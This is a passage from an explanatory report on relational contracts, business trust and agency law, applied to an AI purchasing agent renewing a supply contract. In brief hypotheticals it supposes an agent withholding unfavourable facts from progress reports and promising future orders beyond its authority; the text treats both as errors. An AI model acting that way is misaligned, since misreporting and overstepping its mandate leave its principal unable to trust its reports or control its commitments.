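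Macaulay's firms took care over some contracts. More than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building, and makers of special machines negotiated carefully because each machine tied up so much of their capital. Within firms, sales departments opposed detailed contracts as an obstacle to selling, purchasing departments thought them a waste of time, and finance departments liked them because they limited risk. An agent's conduct may therefore depend on which department sets it up. If the finance department writes the mandate, the agent will probably read the contract more literally at first than the buyer it replaces.

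The legal scholar Ian Macneil, who developed the theory of relational contracts from the late 1960s, listed ten norms that he thought applied to every contract, including reciprocity, flexibility, solidarity between the parties and restraint in the use of power. He was describing how people actually deal with each other, not how he thought they should. In his account, contracts range from a one-off purchase of a commodity to something like long-term employment, where the relationship matters far more. The list gives an agent an idea of what to look for, but norms like flexibility are too general to settle who should pay for a cancelled order.

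### The same questions in California

Hadfield and Bozovic put similar questions to 30 Californian businesses half a century later. They found some by cold-calling firms around San Francisco and Los Angeles and others through personal contacts. The interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two and a half hours, nearly always with a senior executive. The researchers planned to ask every firm about an outside relationship that was important to its innovation, but 12 of the 30 did not consider themselves innovative, so the researchers asked those firms about an important customer or supplier instead.

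These 12 firms, which made products such as candy, plastic bags, brakes and motorcycle wheels, gave much the same answers as Macaulay's. They wrote few contracts, ignored those they had when something went wrong, and relied on reputation and the threat of taking their business elsewhere. A clothing manufacturer's forms gave customers no right to cancel, but in practice it let them cancel early on. If production was well under way, it asked them to take the unfinished clothes at a discount or find another use for them. If the shops then refused the finished clothes, the manufacturer and its customer might restyle them for other shops or split the loss.

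The customs were specific and differed between trades. A customer who ordered the wrong shopping bags had to accept them, though the maker might offer a discount. A customer who made a mistake in ordering clothes didn't have to pay for it if the manufacturer had failed to double-check the order. In the wheel trade, a supplier of defective material had to replace it but didn't have to pay for wheels the manufacturer had already made from it, because the manufacturer should have checked. A language model with a general sense of fairness could easily get one of these wrong. For example, it might decide that whoever made the mistake should pay, which is roughly the custom for bags, and wrongly charge a clothing customer whose order the manufacturer hadn't double-checked.

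The other 18 firms had between ten and more than 75,000 employees, and they described relationships such as developing a product jointly with another company. They wrote long contracts with the help of lawyers, amended them as the work changed and consulted them when they disagreed. But they didn't expect to sue either. An executive in consumer electronics who said "I cite contracts all the time" also said that neither side intended to take the contract to court. The executives said litigation was too slow and expensive, and that it put off other partners. Some thought they might sue if the company's survival was at stake. Otherwise they punished a breach as Macaulay's firms had, by ending the relationship or letting others hear about it. News of a breach spread quickly because engineers moved between competing companies.

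Many of the terms in these contracts were too vague to settle much in advance. One executive described a clause that forbade a company to use its partner's technology to improve its own product, but nobody had decided whether fixing a bug counted as an improvement. Another executive signed memoranda of understanding so that both sides would be clear about what they had agreed, although his lawyers considered the documents worthless in court.

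### Contracts as scaffolding

Hadfield and Bozovic begin their explanation of this pattern with the repeated game's assumption that both sides can recognise a breach. If the supplier thinks the manufacturer has broken their understanding, but the manufacturer thinks it has behaved properly, the manufacturer will see the supplier's withdrawal as a breach. A relationship that both want to keep could end by mistake.

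In an established trade, custom prevents disagreements over what counts as a breach. For example, everyone who makes clothes knows roughly when a customer can still cancel. Partners who are inventing something have no such custom. Hadfield and Bozovic imagine a company delivering a device that is twice as fast as planned but uses three times as much power. The partners could disagree in good faith about whether that is a breach, and they couldn't have listed every such outcome beforehand.

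The partners can write down some terms, including vague ones, and rely on legal reasoning to interpret them later. Once the device exists and the facts are known, each side can ask a lawyer whether delivering it breaks the contract. The lawyers may disagree, but they have learned the same methods for interpreting ambiguous terms, so their answers should vary less than those of two people without legal training. Each partner can then predict what the other will treat as a breach and respond to by leaving, which makes the threat to leave work without a judge. Hadfield and Bozovic call this use of documents *scaffolding*, because the formal contract supports the informal relationship while the partners are building it.

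The partners could ask engineers or a trade association instead. Hadfield and Bozovic think law often works better because it always yields an answer. A trade association may reply that it has no established view on the device, whereas a lawyer can apply the rule that a complaint fails if the side making it can't prove it. The partners can also go to court over the few disputes that are worth it, such as who owns a patent.

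Companies also use the contract to judge how much a partner still values the relationship. They can't see this directly, but they can see whether the partner keeps to the small terms, and one executive called the contract a "litmus test". In the notation of the repeated game, it helps each side estimate the other's δ. An agent should expect a partner to be watching for such signs. Executives said they often took out the contract when they were thinking of leaving, and one said you wouldn't want the other party to know you were doing it. An agent that innocently asks a partner what it would cost to end the agreement early could therefore suggest that the manufacturer is about to leave.

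The interviews support the pattern better than the explanation, because thirty interviews can't separate that explanation from other reasons to write things down. Several executives did describe their contracts in these terms. One said the contract was mainly a guide to questions about the relationship, and that the remedy for a breach was to stop doing business with the company. But Macaulay had already found that firms also use detailed contracts to tell their own factories what to make and to stop their salespeople from giving things away. A partner may also behave better because it could be sued, even if both sides say they never think about it.

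All 12 firms that called themselves non-innovative were small, so their answers don't show how large companies handle routine suppliers. Hadfield and Bozovic mention work by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein suggesting that large manufacturers' procurement contracts may no longer fit Macaulay's account. They reply that size can't be the whole explanation, because innovative firms with as few as ten employees also relied heavily on contracts. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a large firm buying ordinary parts behaves like the candy maker or like the chip company.

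Each executive also chose which relationship to talk about, and probably chose one that was working. People may like to describe themselves as settling things over the phone. Hadfield and Bozovic didn't collect the firms' own contracts and took their examples of vague wording from published ones, so checking what firms sign requires other methods, such as coding large samples of contracts. Interviews are good for uncovering practices that nobody wrote down, such as who pays for a mistaken order of clothes.

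### Braiding formal and informal terms

Formal terms can also help partners come to trust each other in the first place. In *Braiding*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010) studied contracts for joint innovation, including one between the drug companies Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb. The partners can't describe a product that doesn't exist yet, so the formal part of their contract requires them to exchange information about how the work is going, without necessarily obliging anyone to buy or sell anything. From these exchanges, each partner learns how capable the other is and how it reacts to trouble. Informal commitments grow out of what they learn, and Gilson and colleagues call this combination of formal terms and informal commitments *braiding*.

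Here the contract helps to produce trust, which most research on informal contracts had treated as something the parties either had or lacked at the start. Gilson, Sabel and Scott add in *Contracting for Innovation* that the partners' knowledge of each other makes it costly to switch to someone else, so each has less reason to take advantage of the other.

Braiding and scaffolding differ in what courts do. Scaffolding works even if no one could ever sue. In a braided contract, courts may penalise a company that breaks the rules for sharing information, but they don't force it to complete the project. Gilson and colleagues think the penalties should stay light, and argue that mild enforcement of the right terms reinforces informal cooperation. But laboratory experiments have produced much evidence that formal enforcement can displace informal cooperation, and less that the two reinforce each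 other. Both accounts could be true of different clauses in the same contract.

Jennejohn (2015), in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, looked at a broader range of alliance agreements and found that many lacked braiding terms where the theory predicts them. He argues that opportunism is only one of several kinds of problems partners face, and that they design their contracts around the mix they have.

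Suppose the manufacturer and its supplier now agree to develop a new part together, under a contract that requires monthly progress reports but no purchase. An agent that looks only for enforceable promises would conclude that the manufacturer is free to leave at any time. Legally it may be, but leaving would lose what the two firms have learned about each other. Another agent might put the relationship first and neglect the reports, assuming that firms on good terms don't need them. That could do just as much damage, because the supplier may be using the reports to decide whether to commit more engineers. An agent with a narrow mandate on price may also be tempted to withhold anything from the reports that might weaken its position at the next negotiation.

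### Leniency and strictness among merchants

Interviews with executives mostly concern relationships that are still going. Bernstein has studied what happens when relationships fail, using the records of trades that run their own tribunals. *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996) examines the National Grain and Feed Association, which has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896 and uses industry experts as arbitrators.

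The people who decided the association's cases were reluctant to rely on custom, and would not let trade custom or the parties' past dealings change a written contract or the association's rules. Ordinary American courts are more willing to do so. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the standard American law on the sale of goods, judges are to consider custom and past conduct when they work out what the parties agreed.

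Bernstein explains this by distinguishing two kinds of norm. Traders follow *relationship-preserving norms* while they expect to keep dealing with each other, for example by accepting a late delivery, extending a deadline or letting a buyer off an order. Once the relationship is over, they want a tribunal to apply *end-game norms*, which are the strict written terms. A trader can sincerely want both, each at its own stage. This fits the repeated game, in which forgiveness brings no benefit once no later dealings remain.

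Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, found plenty of leniency in the case records and in surveys of merchants and mills. In one case, the seller had changed the payment schedule numerous times, and the buyer had consistently failed to meet it, before the seller filed a claim. Such patience is sensible in cotton because it's hard to tell cheating from bad luck. Bad weather or a storage mishap can spoil an honest seller's shipment. After several bad shipments, a buyer can be more confident that something is wrong, and other traders are more likely to believe a complaint. Even arbitration need not end the relationship permanently. One mill said it would probably deal again with a merchant it had taken to arbitration, after waiting "one or two seasons".

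Of the cases that one cotton tribunal heard between 1975 and 1996, 54% were clearly between parties who did not intend to deal with each other again, and Bernstein thought another 18% might fairly be counted with them. The rest were mainly factual disputes about late payment and late delivery. Macaulay had similarly thought that the most common business contract case in the appeal courts was probably a dealer suing a manufacturer for ending its franchise, when the dealer had no relationship left to protect.

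In most of the end-game cases, a particular event had upset the relationship, such as financial trouble, an office closing, a change of control or the retirement of someone directly involved. Bernstein wasn't writing about AI, but a handover from a purchasing manager to an AI agent resembles a retirement, and the supplier may be less forgiving until it knows whether the old understanding still holds.

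These findings affect how an agent should interpret its principal's past conduct. Suppose the supply contract lets the manufacturer deduct $5,000 for each late delivery. The supplier has been late four times in two years, and the manufacturer has never made the deduction. An agent that considers only the contract claims the uncollected $20,000. If it considers only past conduct, it concludes that the manufacturer doesn't care about late deliveries and gives up the clause at renewal for a small discount.

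Both agents have misread the manufacturer. It let the late deliveries pass because the supplier was doing it favours too, and it may still want the clause in case the supplier gets a new owner who stops trying. Past leniency doesn't show that a principal has given up its written right. Unless the agent has other information, it should keep the clause in the contract but not claim the deductions while the relationship is in good order.

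The same goes for the supplier's leniency. The supplier has forgiven late payments, but it can return to the written payment terms whenever it likes, and pressing it hard at renewal would give it a good reason to. An agent might miss this and treat late payment as a free loan that the manufacturer can always count on.

But a principal can lose a right by not using it. The cotton and grain tribunals protect lenient traders by refusing to treat past forgiveness as a change to the contract. Bernstein argues that this makes traders more willing to be flexible, since they risk less by it. Leniency is riskier in the ordinary courts, and Letkewicz, Hoover and Lacey (2026), in *Course of Performance as Contract Amendment or Waiver*, warn businesses that repeatedly accepting late deliveries without objection may weaken their protections under the written contract. A clause can reduce this risk. Transactional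 Lawyer (2017) reports on a Texas lease which provided that accepting late rent did not waive any of the landlord's rights. The lower courts ruled for the tenant, partly on the ground that the landlord had waived the late payments, but the state's supreme court reversed.

An agent that forgives a late delivery could therefore add a friendly line saying that it is making an exception this time. An AI agent might do better here than a busy purchasing manager, who would probably not bother. The line would need careful wording, since Macaulay's businessmen disliked any hint of legal threats.

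An agent could learn the strict norms of the grain trade fairly easily. Bernstein (2007), in *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work*, notes that the association publishes its trade rules and arbitration decisions online, and that the rules apply only where the parties' own contract doesn't provide otherwise. Nobody publishes the lenient norms in the same way. They show up in phone calls, in claims that no one made, and in the background of cases that reached arbitration for other reasons. An agent that works from public documents would therefore know much more about how grain traders end their relationships than about how they maintain them.

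Bernstein's records are better evidence of what people did than an executive's memory, but they have the opposite bias from the interviews because they come from disputes that the parties failed to settle themselves. Cotton and grain merchants also belong to associations with detailed rules and cheap arbitration. The manufacturer and its supplier may have neither, which would make the strict terms harder to enforce and leave the manufacturer more dependent on the supplier's goodwill. The distinction between the two kinds of norm probably still applies to them, because it follows from the value of future dealings rather than from anything peculiar to cotton.

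To apply it, the agent has to know whether the relationship is likely to continue. If a supplier delivers late but expects to be in business next year, the agent should be patient. If the supplier is about to close, the agent may need to make a claim promptly, before other creditors take what is left. The contract won't show which situation the agent is in, but news of a takeover or unpaid bills might help, as might the manufacturer's own plans, if someone tells the agent about them. The agent also has to be careful about acting on a guess, because a supplier that receives a formal claim may end a relationship it would otherwise have continued.

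## Measurements of what business relationships are worth

The executives and merchants whom Macaulay, Bernstein and others studied wanted to keep certain relationships but rarely put a figure on their value. An agent deciding whether to take a $60,000 saving needs at least a rough estimate. Economists have looked for one in cases where a firm turned down money to stay on good terms with someone, since the relationship must have been worth at least what the firm gave up.

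### Roses before Valentine's Day

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) examines Kenya's rose trade, where exporters sell directly to foreign wholesalers with almost no enforceable contracts. Exporters can also sell at auction in the Netherlands, where the auction house certifies the roses and collects the buyer's money. In a direct sale, the wholesaler could refuse to pay and say the roses arrived wilted, and the exporter could say they hadn't. Of 74 producers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and less than a third of those 32 had written terms on volume, quality or delivery dates.

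Rose prices in direct sales stay fairly steady all year, but auction prices jump before Valentine's Day. An exporter who has promised roses to a wholesaler could then earn more by sending them to auction. *The value of international business relationships*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights, gives the example of a farmer who sells a florist roses for $10,000 when they would fetch $25,000 at auction. The farmer gives up $15,000 and so must value the relationship at that much or more.

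The florist is also tempted, because it could take the roses and keep the $10,000. Together the two temptations come to $25,000, the auction value of the shipment. A promise is self-enforcing only if the future gains from keeping it exceed the temptation to break it, so if both sides resist, those gains must total at least $25,000. Macchiavello and Morjaria could therefore estimate the minimum value of a relationship without knowing anyone's costs or plans. For each season, they used the most that a wholesaler's roses would have fetched at auction in any one week.

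They applied this to customs records of 189 established relationships. In the season before the disputed election of December 2007, the floor averaged 3.84 weeks of the relationship's revenue, and ranged from 0.75 to 30.72 weeks. The average was 2.70 weeks for the buyer and 1.61 for the seller, which add up to more than the total, probably because the calculation counts a negative value for the seller as zero. Microeconomic Insights puts the average relationship at no less than 20% of yearly turnover, but 3.84 weeks is only about 7% of a year. The original paper's figure is safer to use.

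A floor could be far below the true value, so Macchiavello and Morjaria examined weeks when the auction price was unexpectedly high. If a relationship were only just valuable enough to withstand the temptation to sell at auction, the two sides would have to trade about 1% fewer roses for every 1% rise in the price. The estimated drop was 0.94%, which suggests that the floor is close to the true value, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.37. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks with high auction prices. The traders apparently limited the temptation by reducing the order, and a purchasing agent could do the same when it doubts a supplier's promise.

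Relationships also gained value with age, with estimated value rising by roughly half when the number of past shipments doubled. Part of this increase is built into the method, because larger orders automatically raise the floor on estimated value. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue that orders grew because buyers gradually learned that an exporter was reliable. They compared each relationship with itself in earlier seasons, so the increase doesn't simply reflect the less valuable relationships ending.

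### Whom a supplier lets down in a crisis

In January 2008, violence after the election kept workers away from many rose farms. Firms in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, and they had to choose which orders to fill. They cut their auction sales by about half but their direct sales by only about 16%, although most direct buyers were paying less than the auctions.

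Deliveries to direct buyers held up better the older the relationship was, up to about 500 past shipments, and then got worse. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by what a buyer would infer from a missed delivery. A new customer was not yet worth much effort. A very old customer already knew that the exporter was reliable and would blame the violence. The customers in between were valuable and still unsure how reliable the exporter was.

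The manufacturer in the running case has bought from its supplier for years. If the supplier suddenly loses half its workers, it may serve a newer customer first and deliver the manufacturer's parts late, because it trusts the manufacturer to understand. An agent that took the delay as a sign of a failing relationship and sent a formal claim would punish the supplier for that trust.

A buyer can be more patient with a delayed supplier when its other suppliers are still delivering. Martinez (2026), in *Trade relationships during and after a crisis*, studied Colombian flower exporters whose routes to cargo terminals were disrupted by extreme weather in 2010–11. Martinez found that American importers with few affected suppliers tended to put up with the delays, while heavily exposed importers changed partners more often and were more likely to leave the market. In the repeated game, a good alternative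 supplier lowers the value of a relationship. Here the alternatives also made the relationship easier to keep, because the importer still had flowers to sell while it waited.

Any business relationship can fail if one side can gain enough elsewhere. American trucking companies often carry freight for a regular customer at a fixed rate, and can earn more on the open market when rates there rise. Harris and Nguyen (2025), in *Long-Term Relationships in the US*, found that customers use the threat of ending the relationship to deter carriers from taking those higher rates. But FreightWaves' *Great expectations or paper rates?* reports on research, including data from the pandemic, showing that very tight markets pulled carriers away from long-standing customers. Another paper by Harris and Nguyen found that the open market crowds out low-value relationships, and that relationships make the open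 market thinner and less efficient.

Records of ordinary trade support the same conclusion as the rose data. Monarch and Schmidt-Eisenlohr (2023) report in *Longevity and the Value of Trade Relationships* that more than 80% of American imports come through existing relationships between firms. The longer two firms have traded, the more they trade and the more likely they are to continue. An agent should therefore use a higher δ for a long-standing supplier than for a new one.

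*Trade credit and relationships* (2026), which used data on individual international transactions, found that long relationships also make it easier for buyers to defer payment. In *Trade Credit and Supply Chain Relationships*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a regulation that restricted deferred payment. Firms responded by rearranging their supply chains, and Wu and colleagues conclude that deferred payment had been helping to govern the relationships as well as providing short-term finance. The supplier's tolerance of late payment in the running case is a favour of this kind, and it is visible in the accounts.

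### Customers who later saw a lower price

The trade studies infer a relationship's value from what firms chose to do. A retailer can instead offend some customers at random and measure what it loses. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a 28-month experiment of this kind with more than 50,000 customers. One version of a catalogue offered 36 items at an average of 62% off, and another offered an average of 34% off. Some customers had earlier paid full price.

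Roberto (2012), in *How to anger your best customers*, reports that among these customers, those who received the deeper discounts later placed 14.8% fewer orders than those who received the shallower ones. According to *Time*, 34% of the deeper-discount group placed no orders, compared with 27% of the other group. The effect was largest for the most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. The retailer earned an average of over $90 less from each of them. They also bought less of its other products, and the effect lasted for the whole 28 months. Anderson and Simester put the lost profit at about $155,000 and got similar results with a second firm that sold a different kind of product.

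A selling agent told to clear the stock would have seen only the discounted sales. The lost orders were spread over more than two years, and many of the customers stopped buying altogether. The retailer could trace the loss to the catalogue only because it had a comparison group, which an agent that handles each sale separately does not have.

Time suggests another explanation, that some shoppers take a steep discount as a sign of poor quality. Anderson and Simester say they ruled out the alternatives, and the retailer would have lost the orders under either explanation. More important for an agent, the same discount can have opposite effects on different people. Anderson and Simester's *Long run effects of promotion depth on new versus established customers* describes three other field experiments in which deeper discounts led first-time customers to buy more later and established customers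 to buy less.

A firm does not always lose goodwill when it changes prices. *Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* used data from a firm that had tried several pricing schemes and found that demand was higher when prices varied more around the same average. It concludes that antagonism can't be a major effect. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, varied prices in more than 800 vending machines and found that customer numbers fell just after an increase but then recovered. Vending machine customers probably don't feel that they are owed anything. In the catalogue experiment, the lasting damage came from loyal customers who had earlier paid more.

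Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues measure what they call *subjective value*, which is how negotiators feel about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. In *The Objective Value of Subjective Value* (2010), Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round got better results in the second, both for themselves and for the pair, even after the researchers allowed for the first round's financial results. Good feelings, but not financial results, also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same person again. In an earlier study of MBA students' job offers, satisfaction with the negotiation predicted job satisfaction a year later, but the terms the students had won did not.

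Some of this may reflect temperament, since people who are easily pleased by a negotiation may also be easily pleased by a job. Still, it gives the manufacturer an easy way to check on its agent. Someone, preferably not the agent that will negotiate the next renewal, could ask the supplier how this one went.

### General Motors and Toyota

For decades, American carmakers bought parts much as an agent would if told to "renew at the lowest price". They typically signed one-year contracts, kept as many as six to eight suppliers for each part, and chose among them mainly on price. Toyota kept its suppliers much longer and let many of them design the parts they made.

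In *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, Helper and Henderson (2014) argue that this difference helps explain why General Motors' share of the American market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. Purchased parts made up 70% of the company's total costs and direct labour only 10%, though people usually blamed labour costs for the decline. Parts from Japanese suppliers had about a tenth as many defects as parts from American ones. Japanese carmakers also needed 1.7 million hours of engineering to develop a car, compared with 3.2 million for American firms, and suppliers' contributions accounted for a third of the gap.

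The most useful figures come from research by Jeffrey Dyer and Nile Hatch, cited by Helper and Henderson, on American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and a US carmaker. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier cut its defects by 50% for Toyota but by only 26% for its largest American customer. Because the same suppliers served both buyers, the difference can't be explained by Toyota having better suppliers. Goodwill can't explain all of it either, because Toyota's engineers also worked closely with suppliers on their problems. But a supplier has less reason to let a buyer's engineers in if it expects that buyer to leave over a small difference in price.

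Toyota pressed its suppliers hard on cost and defects, bought less from those that fell short, and eventually dropped any that didn't improve. It collected more data on their performance than General Motors did, and used the data to find out what was going wrong. An agent that protects a relationship can therefore still ask for lower prices every year, as Toyota did, provided it helps the supplier find the savings and leaves it a reasonable profit.

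General Motors tried to change. By 1989 its suppliers were more likely than Ford's or Chrysler's to expect help from their customer if a rival offered a better deal. Then GM lost nearly $5 billion in North America in 1991, and its new purchasing chief, Ignacio López, demanded that suppliers bid again for all their contracts. By 1993 suppliers again thought they couldn't trust GM.

Gibbons and Henderson explain why such trust is slow to return. A supplier has to believe the buyer's promise and understand what it covers, which they call the problems of credibility and clarity. Each problem makes the other worse, because when the buyer does something unexpected, the supplier can't tell whether the buyer is cheating or they had misunderstood each other. Other carmakers struggled to copy Toyota even though there were more than 300 books about it. A manufacturer whose agent has squeezed a supplier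 shouldn't expect to repair the damage with a better-worded mandate the following year.

Squeezing suppliers may well have been General Motors' most profitable policy while it had little competition, because keeping them replaceable stopped them from bargaining for a share of its large profits. The company also designed unattractive cars and ran its factories badly, so nobody can say how much of its later loss of market share came from its treatment of suppliers.

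Helper's *Economies of scope and relational contracts* reports from American customs data that Japanese carmakers have half as many suppliers per part as American ones and relationships that last 70% longer, even after allowing for the type of product. Toyota works closely even with suppliers of commodities. An agent therefore needs to know how its principal does business, and can't assume that a relationship is worth little because the part is ordinary.

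### Whether contracts replace relationships

An agent with access to the files might read a detailed contract as a sign of a weak relationship. That would follow if firms wrote things down only when they didn't trust each other. The manufacturers Macaulay studied make this sound plausible, because they trusted their regular suppliers and neglected the paperwork.

Studies of larger samples mostly contradict it. In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger used data on companies that bought information services from outside firms to test whether formal contracts and relationships were substitutes or complements. More customised contracts were associated with closer cooperation, and the two together were associated with better results. Ryall and Sampson (2009), in *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, coded the terms of 52 contracts for joint technology development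 in telecommunications and microelectronics. Firms that frequently made such deals wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties.

This agrees with what Hadfield and Bozovic heard from innovative companies in California, which wrote long contracts with partners they had no intention of suing. The penalties are harder to reconcile with those interviews, because a firm that never expects to go to court has little reason to negotiate penalties. Bernstein's end-game norms suggest that the firms may want them only for when the relationship is over.

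Ryall and Sampson's result also held whether a firm dealt repeatedly with the same partner or with different ones. Some of the extra detail may therefore come from practice in drafting contracts, and that part would not show how well two particular firms get on.

*Do Networks Govern Contracts?* (Jennejohn, 2022) found that companies in highly innovative markets use formal contracts more as they become better connected. Most theories of informal trade predict the opposite, because news spreads quickly when a well-connected firm cheats. Jennejohn's explanation is that technical secrets spread through the same connections. For example, the engineers who carried news of a breach between Californian companies could also carry designs.

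These findings probably conflict with Macaulay's less than they seem to. The firms he studied, like the candy and plastic bag makers in Hadfield and Bozovic's study, mostly dealt in established products. The studies that found detailed contracts alongside close relationships looked at technology and information services, where custom settles fewer of the questions a contract leaves open. A strong relationship is therefore consistent with a thin contract for the manufacturer's ordinary part and a detailed one for a part that the two firms are developing together.

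### Applying the figures to one supplier

The manufacturer in the running case buys $260,000 of parts a month, or about $60,000 a week. The average Kenyan rose relationship was worth 2.7 weeks' purchases to the buyer. If the manufacturer's relationship were worth the same number of weeks, its value would be $162,000, and the squeeze that saves $60,000 would lose money on average if it had more than a 37% chance of ending the relationship. This is close to the 32% in the earlier example, which did not use the rose data.

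But the rose buyers' estimates ran from 0.77 to 10.64 weeks, which for the manufacturer means about $46,000 to $638,000. At the bottom of that range, the squeeze pays even if the supplier is certain to withdraw its favours. The value of the manufacturer's relationship could also fall outside that range, because machine parts aren't perishable like roses and the manufacturer can go to court. An agent can't tell from the average what this supplier is worth, but the average is a reason to investigate before threatening a long-standing supplier.

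The firm's own records may narrow the range. A long history of deliveries, growing orders, and late payments the supplier tolerated all suggest a relationship worth protecting. The supplier's pricing during a past shortage is even better evidence. If it could have gained $20,000 by raising its usual price and didn't, it probably valued the manufacturer's future business at $20,000 or more. That indicates how much the supplier would put up with before leaving, but not what the manufacturer would lose if the supplier left.

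For the manufacturer's side, the agent could look for savings that the old purchasing manager passed up. If she knew that the supplier was short of orders and didn't push for the $60,000, she acted as though the relationship was worth more to the firm than the money. But she may instead have missed the opportunity, or liked the salesman. The order history looks the same in each case, so the agent would have to ask her.

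## How the law reads instructions and unwritten terms

A purchasing manager who passes up a $60,000 saving to keep a supplier may have to justify the decision to her employer. Courts judge such decisions under agency law, which covers people and companies that agree to act for a principal, under the principal's control, and can make contracts that bind it. The main American summary of these rules is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). It isn't a statute, but DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits it and two earlier versions with bringing the states' rules closer together. Courts developed the rules for people, so they apply more clearly to the manager than to an AI agent that takes over her job.

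### What the manager may do

An agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to, based on what the principal has said and done. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, reprints the Restatement's test of what is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, she must read it that way. Otherwise she must read it as a reasonable person in her position would, given the circumstances she has notice of and her duty to the principal. Her authority also covers acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. For example, a driver who takes a package across the country for someone may buy fuel on that person's behalf.

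Under this test, an agent may sometimes pay more than the minimum for a reason the principal never mentioned. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it in an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority, because the employer stressed the urgency and didn't say how to send the document. An explicit limit would change the answer. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give a version in which the employer sets a maximum of $100, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the other $50.

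"Renew at the lowest price" falls between these two cases. The manufacturer wants a low price, but the word "renew" shows that it also wants to keep buying from this supplier. If the manager knows about the rushed orders and has no other guidance, she could reasonably take the instruction to mean the lowest price the supplier will accept without ending its favours, and so not threaten to leave. If her employer knows about the favours and tells her to make the threat anyway, she must make it, because an agent has to follow lawful instructions. A ceiling of $250,000 would also bind her, even if she thought the relationship was worth paying more to keep.

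A new manager with no notice of the favours could just as reasonably make the threat. The same five words therefore give two agents different authority, depending on what each knows about the supplier. But the new manager can't avoid finding out, because agents owe a duty of care. They must act with the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and a diligent buyer would check the order history before threatening a long-standing supplier.

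Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority also ends when she should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If the only other qualified supplier goes bankrupt the week after the manufacturer gives its instruction, the manager shouldn't assume that she may still threaten to switch suppliers.

Wanting to protect a relationship doesn't entitle an agent to make new commitments. Open Casebook describes a 2018 case in which a tax and estate lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that was part of a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. Similarly, a manager assigned to renew one supply contract probably couldn't promise the supplier five years of exclusive orders to preserve the relationship.

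The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that if an agent reads an ambiguous instruction reasonably but wrongly, the principal bears the loss. A principal that cares about a relationship therefore has both a legal and a commercial reason to tell the agent so.

### Loyalty and the duty to inform

An agent has a fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, and DeMott treats this duty as a benchmark for interpreting instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes DeMott's view that an agent can't exploit gaps in her instructions for her own benefit or a third party's unless the principal consents. A price concession to the supplier can therefore be loyal or disloyal, depending on whom the manager means to benefit. She may make it because the manufacturer will gain from the supplier's favours later, but not because the supplier gives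 her presents or because she feels sorry for the salesman.

Desai and Riedl also list a duty to refrain from acts that may injure the principal's enterprise. A manager who insulted the supplier for no reason might well breach it. The duty probably doesn't forbid the squeeze, since it would be a stretch to apply it to a lawful threat she made to follow an instruction. But it does suggest that she shouldn't treat the price as her only concern.

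Whether she must tell the manufacturer is easier to answer. An agent has to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have or that are material to the agent's duties. A possible saving of $60,000 is clearly such a fact. The manager may be entitled to pass it up, but she should report that it was available and why she didn't take it. If she plans to take it, she should mention the favours that doing so would put at risk. In either case the report is most useful before she signs, while the manufacturer can still overrule her. Kolt adds that an agent must sometimes ask the principal to clarify an instruction.

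A manager who keeps information to herself can also cause legal trouble. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) explains that when a principal's dealings with third parties are at issue, courts generally treat the principal as knowing whatever its agent knows that is relevant to the agent's duties. Suppose the supplier tells the manager that it is buying a machine solely to serve this customer. In a later dispute, a court may treat the manufacturer as having known this, even if she never passed it on. If courts extend the rule to AI agents, they could treat a firm as knowing the contents of thousands of messages that none of its employees has read.

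### What the supplier can rely on

Agency law protects the supplier through *apparent authority*, which depends on what the supplier reasonably believes about the agent's powers because of something the manufacturer has said or done. An agent's own conduct can't normally create it, but DeMott and Tan note an exception where the principal makes the agent its sole point of contact with the other side. A manufacturer that has an AI agent handle all its dealings with a supplier might fall under this exception. If the agent then promised next year's orders to win a discount, the supplier might be able to hold the manufacturer to the promise even though the agent's private instructions forbade it.

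Contract law adds implied terms to what the two firms wrote. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, judges consider the firms' conduct under the present contract, their conduct under earlier ones (*course of dealing*), and custom in the trade (*trade usage*). If these conflict with the written terms, the written terms normally prevail. Years of rushed orders might help a court decide what "prompt delivery" means. But if the contract allows 30 days, the manufacturer can't use the supplier's past favours to demand parts in ten.

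The Code also requires parties to perform and enforce every contract in *good faith*, defined as honesty and reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The duty doesn't extend to negotiating a new contract, so the timing of a threat matters. If the manufacturer refuses to pay for parts it has already ordered unless the supplier cuts the price, a court may well find bad faith and refuse to enforce the new price. If it waits until the contract runs out and then threatens to buy elsewhere, it is normally within its rights. Pressing the supplier for a lower price is therefore usually legal, but an agent that checks only legality won't learn whether the manufacturer would gain from it.

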